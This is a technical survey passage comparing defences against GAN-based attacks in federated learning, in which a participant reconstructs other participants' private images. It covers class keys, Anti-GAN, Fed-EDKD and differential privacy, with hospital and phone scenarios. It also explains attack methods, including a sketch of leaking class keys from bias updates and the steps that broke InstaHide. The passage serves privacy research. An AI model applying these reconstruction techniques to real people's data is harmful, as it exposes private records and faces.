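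Li and colleagues recognise that an innocent participant may upload bad gradients by mistake, so their defence reduces a suspect's data transmission rate and leaves the decision about a ban to specialists. That is sensible in a federation with a few dozen members, but specialists can't review thousands of phones in every round. The credential also causes false alarms, for example when a participant with an unreliable connection has to download the model again.

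Cutting the learning rate affects every participant, not only the suspect. With ten participants and a detector that wrongly flags 1% of uploads, the server gets a false alarm in about one round in ten. If each alarm cuts the learning rate to a tenth for ten rounds, training runs at the low rate 63% of the time. Assuming that progress is proportional to the learning rate, training takes 2.3 times as long even when nobody attacks. A malicious participant could also trigger alarms on purpose to stall training for everyone. Reducing the weight of the suspect's own update would avoid both problems, but it would not keep the attacker's generator from using the shared model.

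### Limiting every participant's influence

The server can also limit the effect of every upload without identifying the attacker. Huang and colleagues tested this by clipping the values in all updates. The attack on MNIST digits worked with limits of 4, 1 and 0.5 but failed at 0.1. The shared model's accuracy was 99.1% at a limit of 4 and 97% at 0.1. The server has to do the clipping, because an attacker would not clip its own update.

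They also designed Fed-EDKD, which replaces averaging. In ordinary averaging, the attacker's upload affects every weight in the shared model. In Fed-EDKD, the server does the following in each round:

1. It keeps the participants' local models separate and averages their outputs instead of their parameters. Among ten participants, the attacker's model therefore provides a tenth of every answer.
2. It trains a generator of its own to make artificial images that this group of models classifies confidently and that are spread evenly over the classes.
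3. It trains a new model of the normal size to give the same answers as the group on these images, and sends it to the participants.

The server needs no real data, and the participants train as before. The structural similarity between the attacker's images and real digits fell from 0.49 with Federated Averaging to 0.04, and almost all facial features disappeared from the attacker's reconstructions of the AT&T photographs. Accuracy on digits was 98.5%, higher than with clipping strong enough to stop the attack.

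Fed-EDKD accuses nobody, so it raises no false alarms, but the server has to train two extra networks in each round. Huang and colleagues had in mind an attacker who uploads crafted updates. A passive attacker isn't hindered when the server limits its influence, because it still downloads a model that recognises the victim's class. Like DeGain, Fed-EDKD requires the server to see each participant's model separately, so a federation that uses either defence can't hide individual updates from the server with ordinary secure aggregation.

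## Class keys and disguised training images

Participants can also defend themselves without relying on the server to inspect their models. In one defence, each participant keeps part of the classifier secret. In another, the victim trains on images that no longer look like its own.

### A secret key for each class

The third-party schemes hide the whole model from participants. Sariyildiz, Cinbis and Ayday (2019), in *Key Protected Classification for Collaborative Learning*, hide only its last step. An ordinary classifier turns an image into a list of features, and its last layer holds a vector of learned weights for each class. The class's score is the dot product of the two. Sariyildiz and colleagues replace the learned vectors with random ones, called class keys:

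1. Each participant draws a random key for every class it holds, scales it to length 1 and keeps it secret.
2. The shared model $\phi_\theta$ turns an image $x$ into an embedding, a vector with as many entries as a key, also scaled to length 1.
3. The score for class $c$ is the dot product of the embedding and the key $\psi_c$. Since both have length 1, this is the cosine of the angle between them.
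4. Each participant trains the model to turn the embeddings of its own images towards their keys, and uploads its update as usual.
5. After training, the participants publish their keys. The model then assigns an image to the class whose key gives the highest score.

Suppose the key for handwritten 3s is (0.6, 0.8). A 3 with the embedding (1, 0) scores 0.6. If training moves the embedding to (0.8, 0.6), the score rises to 0.96.

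The usual loss for a classifier compares a class's score with the scores of all the others, which a participant can't compute without their keys. Sariyildiz and colleagues therefore compare it with an average over all possible keys:

$$p(c\mid x)=\frac{\exp\langle\phi_\theta(x),\psi_c\rangle}{\mathbb{E}_\psi[\exp\langle\phi_\theta(x),\psi\rangle]}.$$

For keys from a standard normal distribution, the denominator is $\exp(\tfrac12\|\phi_\theta(x)\|^2)$. The embedding always has length 1, so this is a constant, and they drop it. With $n$ examples, the participant minimises

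$$\lambda\|\theta\|^2-\big(\langle\psi_{c_1},\phi_\theta(x_1)\rangle+\dots+\langle\psi_{c_n},\phi_\theta(x_n)\rangle\big),$$

where λ sets the penalty for large weights. The keys they actually use have length 1, but the average still depends only on the embedding's length, so the objective stays the same.

In the original attack, the attacker changes its fakes so that they score higher for the victim's class $a$. Here the direction of that change is

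$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x}\langle\phi_\theta(x),\psi_a\rangle=\left(\frac{\partial\phi_\theta(x)}{\partial x}\right)^{\!\top}\psi_a.$$

The attacker can use its copy of the model to compute the first factor, which shows how each change to the image moves the embedding. But it doesn't have $\psi_a$, so it doesn't know where the embedding should go. If it guesses the key (−0.8, 0.6), which is at right angles to the victim's, its generator will learn to produce images in a direction where there are no 3s. As with POSEIDON, a false label can still disturb training, but the attacker can't use the victim's response without the key.

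### Longer keys and the fixed layer

Sariyildiz and colleagues compare key length to password length. The dot product of two random keys with $d$ entries is typically about $1/\sqrt d$, which is 0.09 for 128 entries and 0.008 for 16,384. Longer keys therefore make it less likely that a guess resembles a real key, or that two participants pick similar keys by accident.

Long class keys also make the model larger. A last layer with 128 inputs and 16,384 outputs has 2.1 million weights, which slow down training and encourage overfitting. Sariyildiz and colleagues instead use a layer of fixed random weights that all participants share. The normalisation step after it adds only two trainable parameters per output, or 32,768 in total.

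The main drawback is slower training. With MNIST digits divided among two, three or five participants, the fixed layer improved accuracy only for keys of 128 entries. With longer keys it delayed convergence, though the final accuracy was similar. On the AT&T faces, every participant reached at least 95% accuracy without the fixed layer.

On harder images, the key-based loss scored 94.8% on CIFAR-10, against 94.0% for the usual loss, and 73.6% on CIFAR-100, against 74.2%. In these tests one party held all the data and chose all the keys together, so the keys were exactly at right angles. The results show that the loss works, but they don't measure how much the full scheme would reduce accuracy on such images.

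Two participants who hold the same class will choose different keys for it. The best embedding lies halfway between the keys and scores about 0.71 with each. With $m$ participants the score falls to $1/\sqrt m$, or 0.1 for a hundred, which is still well above the 0.008 for an unrelated long key. Sariyildiz and colleagues report no problems with shared classes on digits or faces.

### Attacks with exact, similar and random keys

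To find out how accurately an attacker must guess the victim's key, Sariyildiz and colleagues gave the attacker keys at various distances from it. The distance is 0 for identical keys and about 1.41 for keys at right angles.

| Attacker's key | MNIST digits | AT&T faces |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Attack worked | Attack worked |
| Similar | Unrecognisable at a distance of 0.5 or more | Unrecognisable at 1.1 or more |
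| Random, 16,384 entries | Unrecognisable | Poor images |
| Random, 128 entries | – | Images probably showed one of the people |

In the random-key test on digits, all five participants were attackers. A classifier trained on all of MNIST recognised none of the generated images. The other results rely mainly on visual inspection.

The result in the last row is unlikely to be a lucky guess, because a random 128-entry key comes within 1.1 of a particular real key only about once in 500,000 attempts. More probably, a model that has learned a few dozen classes maps most images close to one of the real keys, so a generator aimed at a random key ends up at the nearest real one. The attacker can't choose its victim this way, but it may still recover someone's face.

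### How the keys can leak

Sariyildiz and colleagues write that an attacker has no signal that would help it guess a key better than chance. The victim's updates provide one. Suppose the last trainable layer produces a vector $u$ by adding a bias $b$ to a weighted sum, and the model scales $u$ to length 1 to get the embedding $\phi$. If $g$ is the score for the victim's class, then

$$\frac{\partial g}{\partial b}=\frac{\psi_a-g\,\phi}{\|u\|}.$$

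At the start of training the embedding is unrelated to the key, so $g$ is close to 0 and the victim's first step moves the bias directly towards $\psi_a$. In a federation of two, the attacker subtracts the old bias from the new one and scales the difference to length 1 to recover the key. The attacker can recover it from the weights in the same way. The fixed layer doesn't prevent this, because the normalisation step after it has a trainable shift for every entry of the output, and this shift acts as the bias if it comes just before the final scaling.

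Sariyildiz and colleagues didn't test such an attacker. The attack is easiest when the victim holds one class and the participants take turns, as in the most alarming experiment by Hitaj and colleagues. If the victim holds several classes, its update mixes their keys, and averaging over many participants also mixes in the other participants' keys. Secure aggregation would help.

The planned publication of the keys is a second problem. The keys never change during training, so they also fit every earlier version of the shared model. An attacker can save one copy of the model per round, wait for the keys and then train its generator against the copies in order. It gets everything a passive GAN attacker would have had in ordinary federated learning, only later. The scheme prevents only the active attack, because by then the victim no longer responds to new fakes.

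### Prediction when nobody holds all the keys

Participants can avoid this by never publishing the keys. Sariyildiz and colleagues suggest this approach for groups that only want a good embedding that each participant can then use for its own purposes.

However, the group no longer has a complete classifier. Suppose hospital A holds the keys for pneumonia and tuberculosis, and only hospital B treats a certain rare lung disease. When a patient with the rare disease comes to A, both of A's scores are low. A can conclude that the patient probably has neither pneumonia nor tuberculosis, but it can't identify the rare disease. The other participants' data still help A by improving the embedding, but A may have joined in order to recognise diseases it has never seen, and it can't do that.

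The hospitals could cooperate on each prediction instead. Hospital A would send the embedding to every key holder, each would return its scores, and A would pick the class with the highest score. But a hospital could read out a key entry by entry by sending 16,384 chosen embeddings, just as a participant could read first-layer weights with chosen images in a careless version of the 2021 protocol. To slow this down, key holders could return only "yes" or "no", or limit the number of requests.

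### Anti-GAN

Class keys require every participant to adopt a new kind of model. *Exploiting Defenses against GAN-Based Feature Inference Attacks in Federated Learning* (Luo and Zhang, 2020) proposes a defence that one participant can use alone. In Anti-GAN, the victim trains its own GAN on its private images and uses the output to disguise them. An attacker who tries to imitate the victim's class then reproduces the disguised images.

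The victim's generator has two aims. The first is to spoil the visual details. The victim divides each fake image into $m$ small windows $w_i$, 5 × 5 pixels in the experiments, and penalises the generator by

$$\mathcal L_{\text{obf}}=\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(\operatorname{Var}(w_i)-v_e\right)^2,$$

where $\operatorname{Var}(w_i)$ is the variance of the pixel values in the window and $v_e$ is the variance that the victim wants. Pixel values run from −1 to 1. With $v_e$ = 0.8, a plain background window has a variance of 0 and a penalty of 0.64. If about half of its pixels are 0.9 and the rest −0.9, the variance is about 0.8 and the penalty almost disappears. The generator therefore fills plain areas with strong contrasts, which hide edges and corners but leave the overall layout.

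The second aim is to keep what a classifier needs. The discriminator never sees the images themselves. It compares the features that $C$, the first layer of ResNet-18, a widely used image network, extracts from real and fake images. With $y$ for the class label, the full objective is

$$\min_G\max_D\;\mathbb{E}_x[\log D(C(x)\mid y)]+\mathbb{E}_z[\log(1-D(C(G(z\mid y))))]+\lambda\,\mathcal L_{\text{obf}}.$$

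A model that Luo and Zhang trained only on these fakes lost roughly 20% of its accuracy on real images, because the shared model's first layer doesn't extract quite the same features as ResNet-18's. They therefore mix each real image $x$ with a fake $x'$ of the same class:

$$\hat x=\mu x+(1-\mu)x'.$$

The victim trains on the disguised images $\hat x$. A larger μ makes the model more accurate but the images less well disguised. Each real image goes into only one mixture.

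### Anti-GAN's results

Luo and Zhang removed one component at a time and measured the loss of accuracy on MNIST relative to a model trained on the real images. They used $v_e$ = 0.4 and μ = 0.5.

| Version | Accuracy lost | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 5% | Best compromise |
| Without the variance loss | 4.1% | Hardly any |
| Without the feature extractor | 11% | Images protected |
| Without mixing | 22.4% | Attacker learned nothing |

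If the ordinary model is 99% accurate, a loss of 5% leaves about 94% and a loss of 22.4% leaves 77%.

In these tests the attacker trained its GAN directly on the disguised images, which is easier than learning from a shared model and so makes the test stricter than the original attack. The attacker recovered some recognisable digits at every value of $v_e$, and they became clearer as μ rose, but it recovered almost nothing recognisable on CIFAR-10. Accuracy loss stayed below 5% on MNIST and CIFAR-100 for every $v_e$ tested, but grew with $v_e$ on CIFAR-10. The defence worked best on varied colour photographs, which the ordinary GAN attack can hardly reproduce anyway.

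Faces matter more, and in a different version of the work Luo and Zhang tested Anti-GAN on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. They reported little loss of accuracy. They say the aim is to keep the outline of a face and blur details such as the eyes and nose. That may suit a model that sorts faces into broad categories, but a model that has to recognise a particular person needs those details.

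Luo and Zhang argue that even an attacker who has unlimited computing power and recovers $\hat x$ exactly can't get back to $x$, because the fake acts as a one-time mask. But a true one-time mask takes every possible value with equal probability and is added with wraparound, like the random numbers in Sharemind, and Anti-GAN's mixture has neither property. At μ = 0.6, a value they used, a white pixel (1) ends up between 0.2 and 1 whatever the fake contains, and a black one (−1) between −1 and −0.2. Handwritten digits are nearly all black and white, so anyone with the mixed image can restore the digit by turning every positive pixel white and every negative one black. Photographs have more shades, so the mixed image only narrows the range of possible values for each pixel. At this μ, a mixed value of 0.9 means that the real one was at least 0.83.

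### Later schemes

Other researchers have also tried to replace what participants train on or share, though not always with a GAN attacker in mind.

*Research and Application of Generative-Adversarial-Network Attacks Defense Method Based on Federated Learning* (2023) presents a scheme called *Defense-GAN*. It ranks the features of the private images with SHAP, a method that estimates how much each part of an input contributes to a prediction, and masks the highest-ranked ones before training. Because these features matter most to the classifier, the claim that accuracy hardly suffers needs a careful test.

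*PPIDSG* (Ma, Yao and Xu, 2023) keeps the classifier on each participant's computer. Each participant cuts its images into blocks of 4 × 4 pixels, rotates, flips and inverts the blocks, swaps their colours and shuffles them. A generator learns to turn ordinary images into similarly scrambled ones, and the participants share only this generator. With ten participants, PPIDSG reached 70.56% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 59.67% for the best rival defence. One pass over the data took about three minutes, while most rivals took less than one.

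The PPIDSG paper assumes that the attacker is a curious server. It reports that such a server could usually infer more than 80% of the labels in a batch from an uploaded classifier, even when participants used other defences. PPIDSG withholds the classifier from the server. The paper doesn't test an attack by a participant with a GAN, who may be better placed than the server because the generator learns with the help of a classifier whose starting weights serve as a key. If all participants use the same key, as averaging the generators seems to require, the attacker can combine it with the shared generator to recover a working classifier.

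The deep shadow defence also targets a server rather than other participants. *Deep shadow defense scheme of federated learning based on generative adversarial network* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2024, not the Zhou and Chen who wrote the survey of attacks) tests it against a server that reconstructs images from gradients. Each participant uses a GAN to generate "shadow" images, trains a shadow model on them and uploads that model's gradients. Accuracy fell only from 97.87% to 97.22% on CIFAR-10 and from 92.24% to 91.59% on CIFAR-100.

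The paper's own measurements suggest that shadow images would be a poor defence against a GAN. On CIFAR-10 the mean squared difference between real and shadow images was 0.0005, so a typical pixel differed by about 2% of the brightness range. An attacker who imitated the shadow images would therefore have pictures that look like the private ones. Shadow images differ from real ones mainly in the features that a network extracts, whereas Anti-GAN tries to keep those features and change the appearance.

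Ma et al. and Zhou et al. measure protection by the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which compares two images pixel by pixel and is lower when they differ more. In Zhou et al.'s test on CIFAR-100, all six defences scored between 7.05 and 7.34 decibels, so the measure hardly separates them. It is also unsuited to GAN attacks, because a new picture of Alice from another angle still shows Alice even though it differs from every training photograph in almost every pixel.

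### The precedent of InstaHide

None of these schemes has a formal guarantee comparable to differential privacy. The evidence for them is that a particular attack failed. InstaHide, an earlier scheme with the same kind of evidence, was soon broken. It was published in 2020 and won second place in that year's Bell Labs Prize. It mixes two private images with several public ones, such as images from the internet, and then flips the sign of each pixel at random. Its designers released a challenge of 5,000 such mixtures made from 100 private images.

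Carlini, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?*, solved the challenge in less than an hour and recovered nearly identical copies of all 100 images. Their attack has three steps:

1. Take the absolute value of every pixel, which undoes the random signs. A pixel of 0.3 may have become −0.3, but its absolute value is still 0.3.
2. Train a neural network to recognise whether two mixtures contain the same private image, and group the mixtures accordingly.
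3. For each group, find the private image that best explains all the mixtures. The public images differ from one mixture to the next and behave like noise.

InstaHide's designers expected that using more public images per mixture would make it safer, but Carlini and colleagues found that it made their attack work better, because the noise averaged out more evenly. Using each private image only once didn't make InstaHide safe either. In a test with 100 private images, each mixed once with three public ones, an attacker who knew the collection of public images identified all three in 69% of cases and could subtract them.

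They also proved a more general limit. If a model can predict an image's label from its encoded version, and the same encoding works for a rich enough set of labelling tasks, then an attacker can tell which of two images an encoding came from. This rules out protection as strong as encryption for any encoding that is useful for general training. The attacker may still be unable to reconstruct the image, so the result leaves room for schemes that hide only its appearance.

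Luo and Zhang reply that attacks of this kind need several mixtures of the same image, while Anti-GAN uses each image once and keeps the fakes secret. The secrecy blocks the single-mixture attack, but ten photographs of Alice, each mixed with a different fake, are close to ten mixtures of the same face. The fakes might average out as InstaHide's public images did, depending on how much they vary, but Luo and Zhang don't report testing this.

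Carlini and colleagues ask designers to make precise claims that others can try to disprove. Class keys come closest to meeting this standard, since Sariyildiz and colleagues state how near a guessed key must be to the real one for the attack to succeed. The only claim for Anti-GAN is that people will find the attacker's pictures hard to recognise.

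## The defences compared

Li and colleagues, who designed the credentials, check node and firewall, compared their scheme with four earlier ones. Several of their conclusions don't match the schemes themselves.

### A published comparison

| | Pathak and colleagues | Phong and colleagues | Yan and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy | Differential privacy | Homomorphic encryption | Buried point, learning-rate cut-off | Trusted third party | Multi-branch network with checks |
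| Participants | Innocent | Innocent | Semi-hostile | Malicious | Semi-hostile |
| Stops the GAN attack | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Scalable | No | Yes | N/A | N/A | Yes |
| Preserves privacy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Li and colleagues are right about Phong's scheme, where participants share a decryption key and so must trust one another. But Pathak and colleagues call their parties "mutually untrusting" and assume that they are honest but curious rather than innocent, meaning that they follow the protocol but may try to learn about one another's data. The "no" for whether Pathak's scheme stops the attack is also doubtful, since the scheme releases one simple classifier after training and a GAN attacker would get very little from it.

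Li and colleagues represent differential privacy with a 2010 scheme that averages logistic regressions once, which is an odd choice for a comparison of defences in deep learning. They cite the user-level method of Geyer and colleagues in their introduction but leave it out of the comparison. They describe it as a restraint on the server, but Geyer and colleagues trust the server and protect each participant's dataset from the other participants, which is the protection needed against a GAN attack.

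The comparison doesn't define "semi-hostile". Li and colleagues' own list of threats includes participants who upload false labels and add classes that don't exist, which is malicious behaviour in the usual sense.

In the scalability row, Li and colleagues give Phong's scheme a "yes" because its paper derives distributed training in formulas, and their own a "yes" because its network can take more branches. A branch handles one view or type of data, so adding a hospital doesn't require a new branch. The row therefore doesn't measure how well a scheme handles more participants. Their text puts Pathak's scheme in the same position as the two marked "N/A", but the table marks it "no".

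Pathak and colleagues' analysis does give a reason for that "no". With $K$ parties, the smallest of which holds $n_{(1)}$ records, the distance between the averaged classifier and one trained on all the data is at most $(K-1)/(n_{(1)}\lambda)$. For their census data and $\lambda = 1$, this bound is 0.0006 with five equal parties. With the same records split equally among a hundred parties, it would be 0.30, about 500 times as large.

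Another published comparison, the survey *Federated Learning Attacks and Defenses* (2022), contradicts the verdict on encryption by listing GAN attacks among those that homomorphic encryption defends against. This listing is wrong for schemes that encrypt only the updates, but reasonable for POSEIDON, which encrypts the model as well. Judging "encryption" or "differential privacy" as a whole is therefore of little use.

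### What each defence removes from the attack

The table below lists the main schemes from the earlier sections, with the evidence for or against each when a participant uses a GAN to attack. "Pictures" means that the researchers judged the result mainly by eye.

| Defence | What it hides, and from whom | Step of the attack it removes | Who must be trusted | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial sharing | Most of each update, from everyone | None | Nobody extra | Pictures: attack worked |
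| Record-level noise | Single records, from everyone | None while the model can learn the class | Nobody, if participants add the noise | Pictures: attack worked at very large ε |
| One noisy release | Local classifiers, from everyone | Repeated downloads | Curator and parties, not to collude | Argument |
| User-level noise | A participant's whole dataset, from the others | Learning a class with one owner | Server, if it adds the noise | Proof |
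| LaDP-FL | Part of each update, from everyone | None, but it blurs the discriminator | Server | Measured passive attack |
| Encrypted updates | Updates and model, from the server | None | All participants | Argument that the attack works |
| Secure aggregation | Single updates, from the server | None | Enough participants, not to collude | Argument that the attack works |
| POSEIDON | The model, from everyone | Reading the model's scores | Parties, to follow the protocol | Proof, on that condition |
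| Interactive training with a helper | The model, from participants | Copying the model | Server, and a helper that doesn't collude | Argument |
| Matrix blinding | Some weights, from participants | Using the copy as a discriminator | Blinding server and loyal users | Measured attack |
| Server-side training in trusted hardware | Data, from the operator; intermediate models, from participants | Downloads during training | Chip maker, and the operator not to pass on models | Argument |
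| Buried point and learning-rate cut-off | Nothing | Training the generator, after an alarm | Server | One demonstration |
| Credentials, check node, firewall | Nothing | Extra downloads, altered uploads | Server and reviewers | Pictures |
| DeGain | Nothing | Uploading the false label | Server, which reads every upload | Measured attack |
| Fed-EDKD | Nothing | Influencing the shared model | Server, which reads every upload | Measured attack |
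| Class keys | Class scores, from other participants | Aiming at the victim's class | Nobody, while the keys stay secret | Pictures and a classifier test |
| Anti-GAN | Visual detail, from everyone | Imitating the real images | Nobody | Pictures |

Only user-level noise and POSEIDON have a proof relevant to the attack. POSEIDON's proof covers only parties that follow the protocol, and user-level noise gives up accuracy on any class that only one participant holds.

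DeGain, Fed-EDKD, the check node and the firewall don't affect a passive attacker.

### What each defence costs

| Defence | Accuracy | Computation and traffic | Effect of more participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial sharing | 99.14% on digits, against 99.17% for pooled data | A tenth of the upload | Little |
| Record-level noise | F1 of 0.230 on hospital records, against 0.295 | Training 4.1 times as long | Little; larger datasets help |
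| One noisy release | Close to pooled data with five equal parties | One exchange | Limit on the error rises |
| User-level noise | 78% with 100 participants and 96% with 10,000, against 97% | About 60 times the computation in the Reddit test | Much better accuracy |
| LaDP-FL | 42%, against 61%, with four classes each | 14% longer than uniform noise | Tested with 100 |
| Encrypted updates | Unchanged | Uploads 3.3 times as large with packing | Slightly larger messages |
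| Secure aggregation | Unchanged | Traffic 1.7 to 2 times as large | More keys and shares |
| POSEIDON | 2 to 3 points lower | From 88 minutes to 58 days | All must stay online |
| Interactive training with a helper | Good, by its designers' account | About 90 times the traffic for one layer | Poor |
| Matrix blinding | Unchanged apart from rounding | Low, by its designers' account | Harder to vet users |
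| Server-side training in trusted hardware | Depends on the noise | Three weeks on 14 machines for one model | Suits millions |
| Buried point and learning-rate cut-off | No figures | False alarms slow everyone | More false alarms |
| Credentials, check node, firewall | No figures | A quick test of each upload | More cases to review |
| DeGain | Almost unchanged | One check of each upload | More false alarms |
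| Fed-EDKD | 98.5% on digits, against about 99% | Two extra networks per round | Server runs every local model |
| Class keys | Within a point of the usual loss, in tests with one party | Slower convergence | Weak scores for widely shared classes |
| Anti-GAN | 5% lower on digits | A GAN on each device that uses it | None |

Luo and Zhang justify their defence, Anti-GAN, partly by arguing that homomorphic encryption and secure multi-party computation take too much time and power for phones and wearable devices. This is true of training on an encrypted model, but secure aggregation less than doubles the traffic. Anti-GAN involves training a GAN, which would also be hard on a watch.

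### Ten hospitals with different patients

Suppose each of ten hospitals treats a patient group that the other nine never see, and they want one model that recognises all ten groups. These conditions are nearly ideal for a GAN attacker because only one hospital holds data for each class, every hospital downloads every version of the model, and the attacker's updates have a weight of one tenth.

The hospitals can't get this model with user-level noise. By the same calculation as for Gboard, the model would have at most an 8% chance of recognising each group at ρ = 0.32.

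The noise would also hide what the hospitals have in common. *A Comparative Benchmark of Federated Learning Strategies for Mortality Prediction* rejected user-level noise for its five care units on the grounds that ε would be 100,000 to a million, "unusably large" whatever the noise scale. This is overstated, because enough noise always lowers ε. With $z$ = 1 and 100 rounds, ε is about 98 at δ = 0.00001. A larger $z$ reduces it further, but the noise then ruins the model.

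To see how badly, suppose $n$ participants take part in all $T$ rounds and train $d$ parameters. Their clipped updates can move the model by at most $TS$ in total. The noise in each round has standard deviation $zS/n$ per parameter, so after $T$ rounds its total length is about $zS\sqrt{dT}/n$. Since ρ = $T/(2z^2)$, the number of rounds cancels:

$$\frac{\text{largest possible movement}}{\text{length of the noise}}=n\sqrt{\frac{2\rho}{d}}.$$

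| Participants | 500,000 trained parameters | 50 trained parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 1.1 |
| 96 | 0.11 | 11 |

These are best cases for ρ = 0.32, in which all the updates point the same way in every round. *Topology-Aware Differential Privacy in Hierarchical Federated Learning* (2025) tested 96 institutions, though it added the noise differently. A network of about 500,000 parameters trained from scratch did no better than guessing. When the institutions started from a pretrained network and trained only a small final part, with roughly 10,000 times fewer parameters, they kept 85% of the non-private accuracy on images and 81% on text.

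Ten hospitals could try the same, but they would be close to the point where it stops working, and the 8% limit on each hospital's own group would still apply. *Statistical Limits and Efficient Algorithms for Differentially Private Federated Learning* (2026) found that user-level noise does less damage when each participant has more examples. Large archives would therefore help the hospitals learn what all their patients share, but not what distinguishes one hospital's group.

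Most of the other defences are impractical here. A detector such as DeGain is likely to flag the hospital with unusual patients. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues warn that differences between participants' data weaken both differential privacy and robust aggregation, which filters out or down-weights odd updates. Pathak and colleagues leave the case of parties with different kinds of data to future work. A hospital joins so that it can recognise the other nine groups, and secret class keys would prevent this.

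The choice of defence depends on what a generated record would reveal. If each group has thousands of patients and the model predicts a common outcome, generated records show what the disease looks like in general. Record-level noise is then probably enough, provided it protects all of a patient's records together and not just a single scan.

If a group has only a few patients, or if the data are faces or other images that identify people, the hospitals need to hide the model as well. POSEIDON is realistic for ten members with a small network, such as one that reads tables of laboratory values. A large imaging network would take far too long to train this way, so the hospitals would need interactive training, matrix blinding or protected hardware, run by an organisation that none of them controls. They would also need to keep the finished model behind a limited query service.

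For tables of data, the hospitals could also replace neural networks with another kind of model. *Federated Learning in Mobile Edge Networks* (2019), a survey, describes a defence against the GAN attack that combines secret sharing with extreme boosting, a method that normally builds a model from many decision trees. A decision tree's output is constant except where it jumps, so it provides no useful gradient for training a generator. However, the scheme relies on a trusted third party to generate signature keys, and boosted trees are poorly suited to images.

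### A million phones

A single phone is a much weaker attacker because it has, on average, a millionth of the weight in each round and may receive the model only a few times.

User-level noise also works far better at this scale. Suppose the phones train a model with 1.35 million parameters for 1,000 rounds, with 2,000 phones per round, so each phone takes part twice. At ρ = 0.32, the largest possible movement is about 31 times the length of the noise, compared with 0.01 for the ten hospitals training a smaller network from scratch. Phones also don't have to upload often. In Geyer and colleagues' test with 10,000 participants, each uploaded the model about 21 times on average, compared with 380 times in the test with 100 participants and no noise.

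This works only for classes that many phones share, such as the words people type. Training locally would work better for recognising each owner's face.

Hardly any of the other defences can handle a million phones. POSEIDON and interactive training need phones that stay online. Matrix blinding needs loyal users, but nobody could tell which users were loyal. A detector that wrongly flags 10% of honest uploads would flag about 200 phones in every round of 2,000. With class keys, the best embedding for a class with a million owners would score about 0.001 with each owner's key. An unrelated key of 16,384 entries typically scores higher by chance, at 0.008.

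Anti-GAN works with any number of participants, but it drains the battery and reduces accuracy, and its protection is unproven. For phones, user-level noise is the practical choice, combined with another method to protect the updates from the server.

### Defences that work together

Secure aggregation complements user-level noise. *Federated Learning in Mobile Edge Networks* points out that differential privacy protects honest participants from malicious ones but works well only if the server is trustworthy. Secure aggregation protects participants from the server but not from each other, so the two together protect against both if each participant adds a share of the noise. Trusted hardware can replace secure aggregation, as in Google's newest system.

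A participant that skips clipping can damage the model, because the server can't check hidden updates. But it can't weaken anyone else's privacy guarantee, because each participant's guarantee depends on their own clipping and on enough participants adding noise.

Noise also protects against an attack that secure aggregation alone does not stop. *Per-element Secure Aggregation against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) describes attacks in which a malicious server alters the shared model so that all participants except the victim send zeros at certain positions. In the hospital example, the server would get 0 + 0 + 10 and learn C's update. If A and B add their shares of the noise to every entry, including the zeros, the server gets 10 plus the full noise.

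The paper's remedy is to reveal an entry of the sum only if enough participants contributed a nonzero value to it. This suits phones, but for the ten hospitals it could hide parameters that only one hospital's patients affect, which the model needs to recognise that hospital's group.

Limits on downloads also work well with user-level noise, because each additional round a participant joins adds to its privacy loss ρ. The timer on Gboard phones works like a credential with a small number of uses, but it applies to every phone and doesn't single out any participant as a suspect.

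### Defences that conflict

*Security of Deep Learning Methodologies* (2019) describes the main conflict between defences. Nearly all privacy defences hide or alter participants' updates, but all the defences widely used at the time against poisoned data needed to see each update unencrypted and before aggregation. DeGain, Fed-EDKD and the firewall also need this access, so a federation can't combine them with ordinary secure aggregation. The server could run the checks inside trusted hardware, or participants could use zero-knowledge proofs to show that they clipped their updates. Proof of clipping limits an active attacker's influence but doesn't show whether the labels are false.

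Strong noise makes a detector ineffective even if the server sees every update. If a participant fully hides its own update in a network of 500,000 parameters with $z$ = 1, the noise is about 700 times as long as the longest update that clipping allows, so a tampered update looks like any other.

Other conflicts come from the training schedule. Li and colleagues' scheme gives participants separate time slots, which makes secure aggregation useless because the sum of one update is the update itself. User-level noise would also have to hide each participant without any averaging. Yan and colleagues' learning-rate cut-off conflicts with noise because false alarms can prolong training. If they make training take 2.3 times as many rounds, as in the earlier example with ten participants, ρ also becomes 2.3 times as large unless the participants add more noise.

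*Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* (2026), designed for banks and hospitals, combines user-level noise with a server that limits the effect of abnormal updates. It protects each institution as a whole, but chiefly against the server. The noise in the shared model should also hinder a participant using a GAN, though published tests of combined systems against this attack are hard to find. Both parts of the design disadvantage a hospital with unusual patients, because the noise hides what only one institution knows and the robust aggregation may discard the hospital's update as abnormal.
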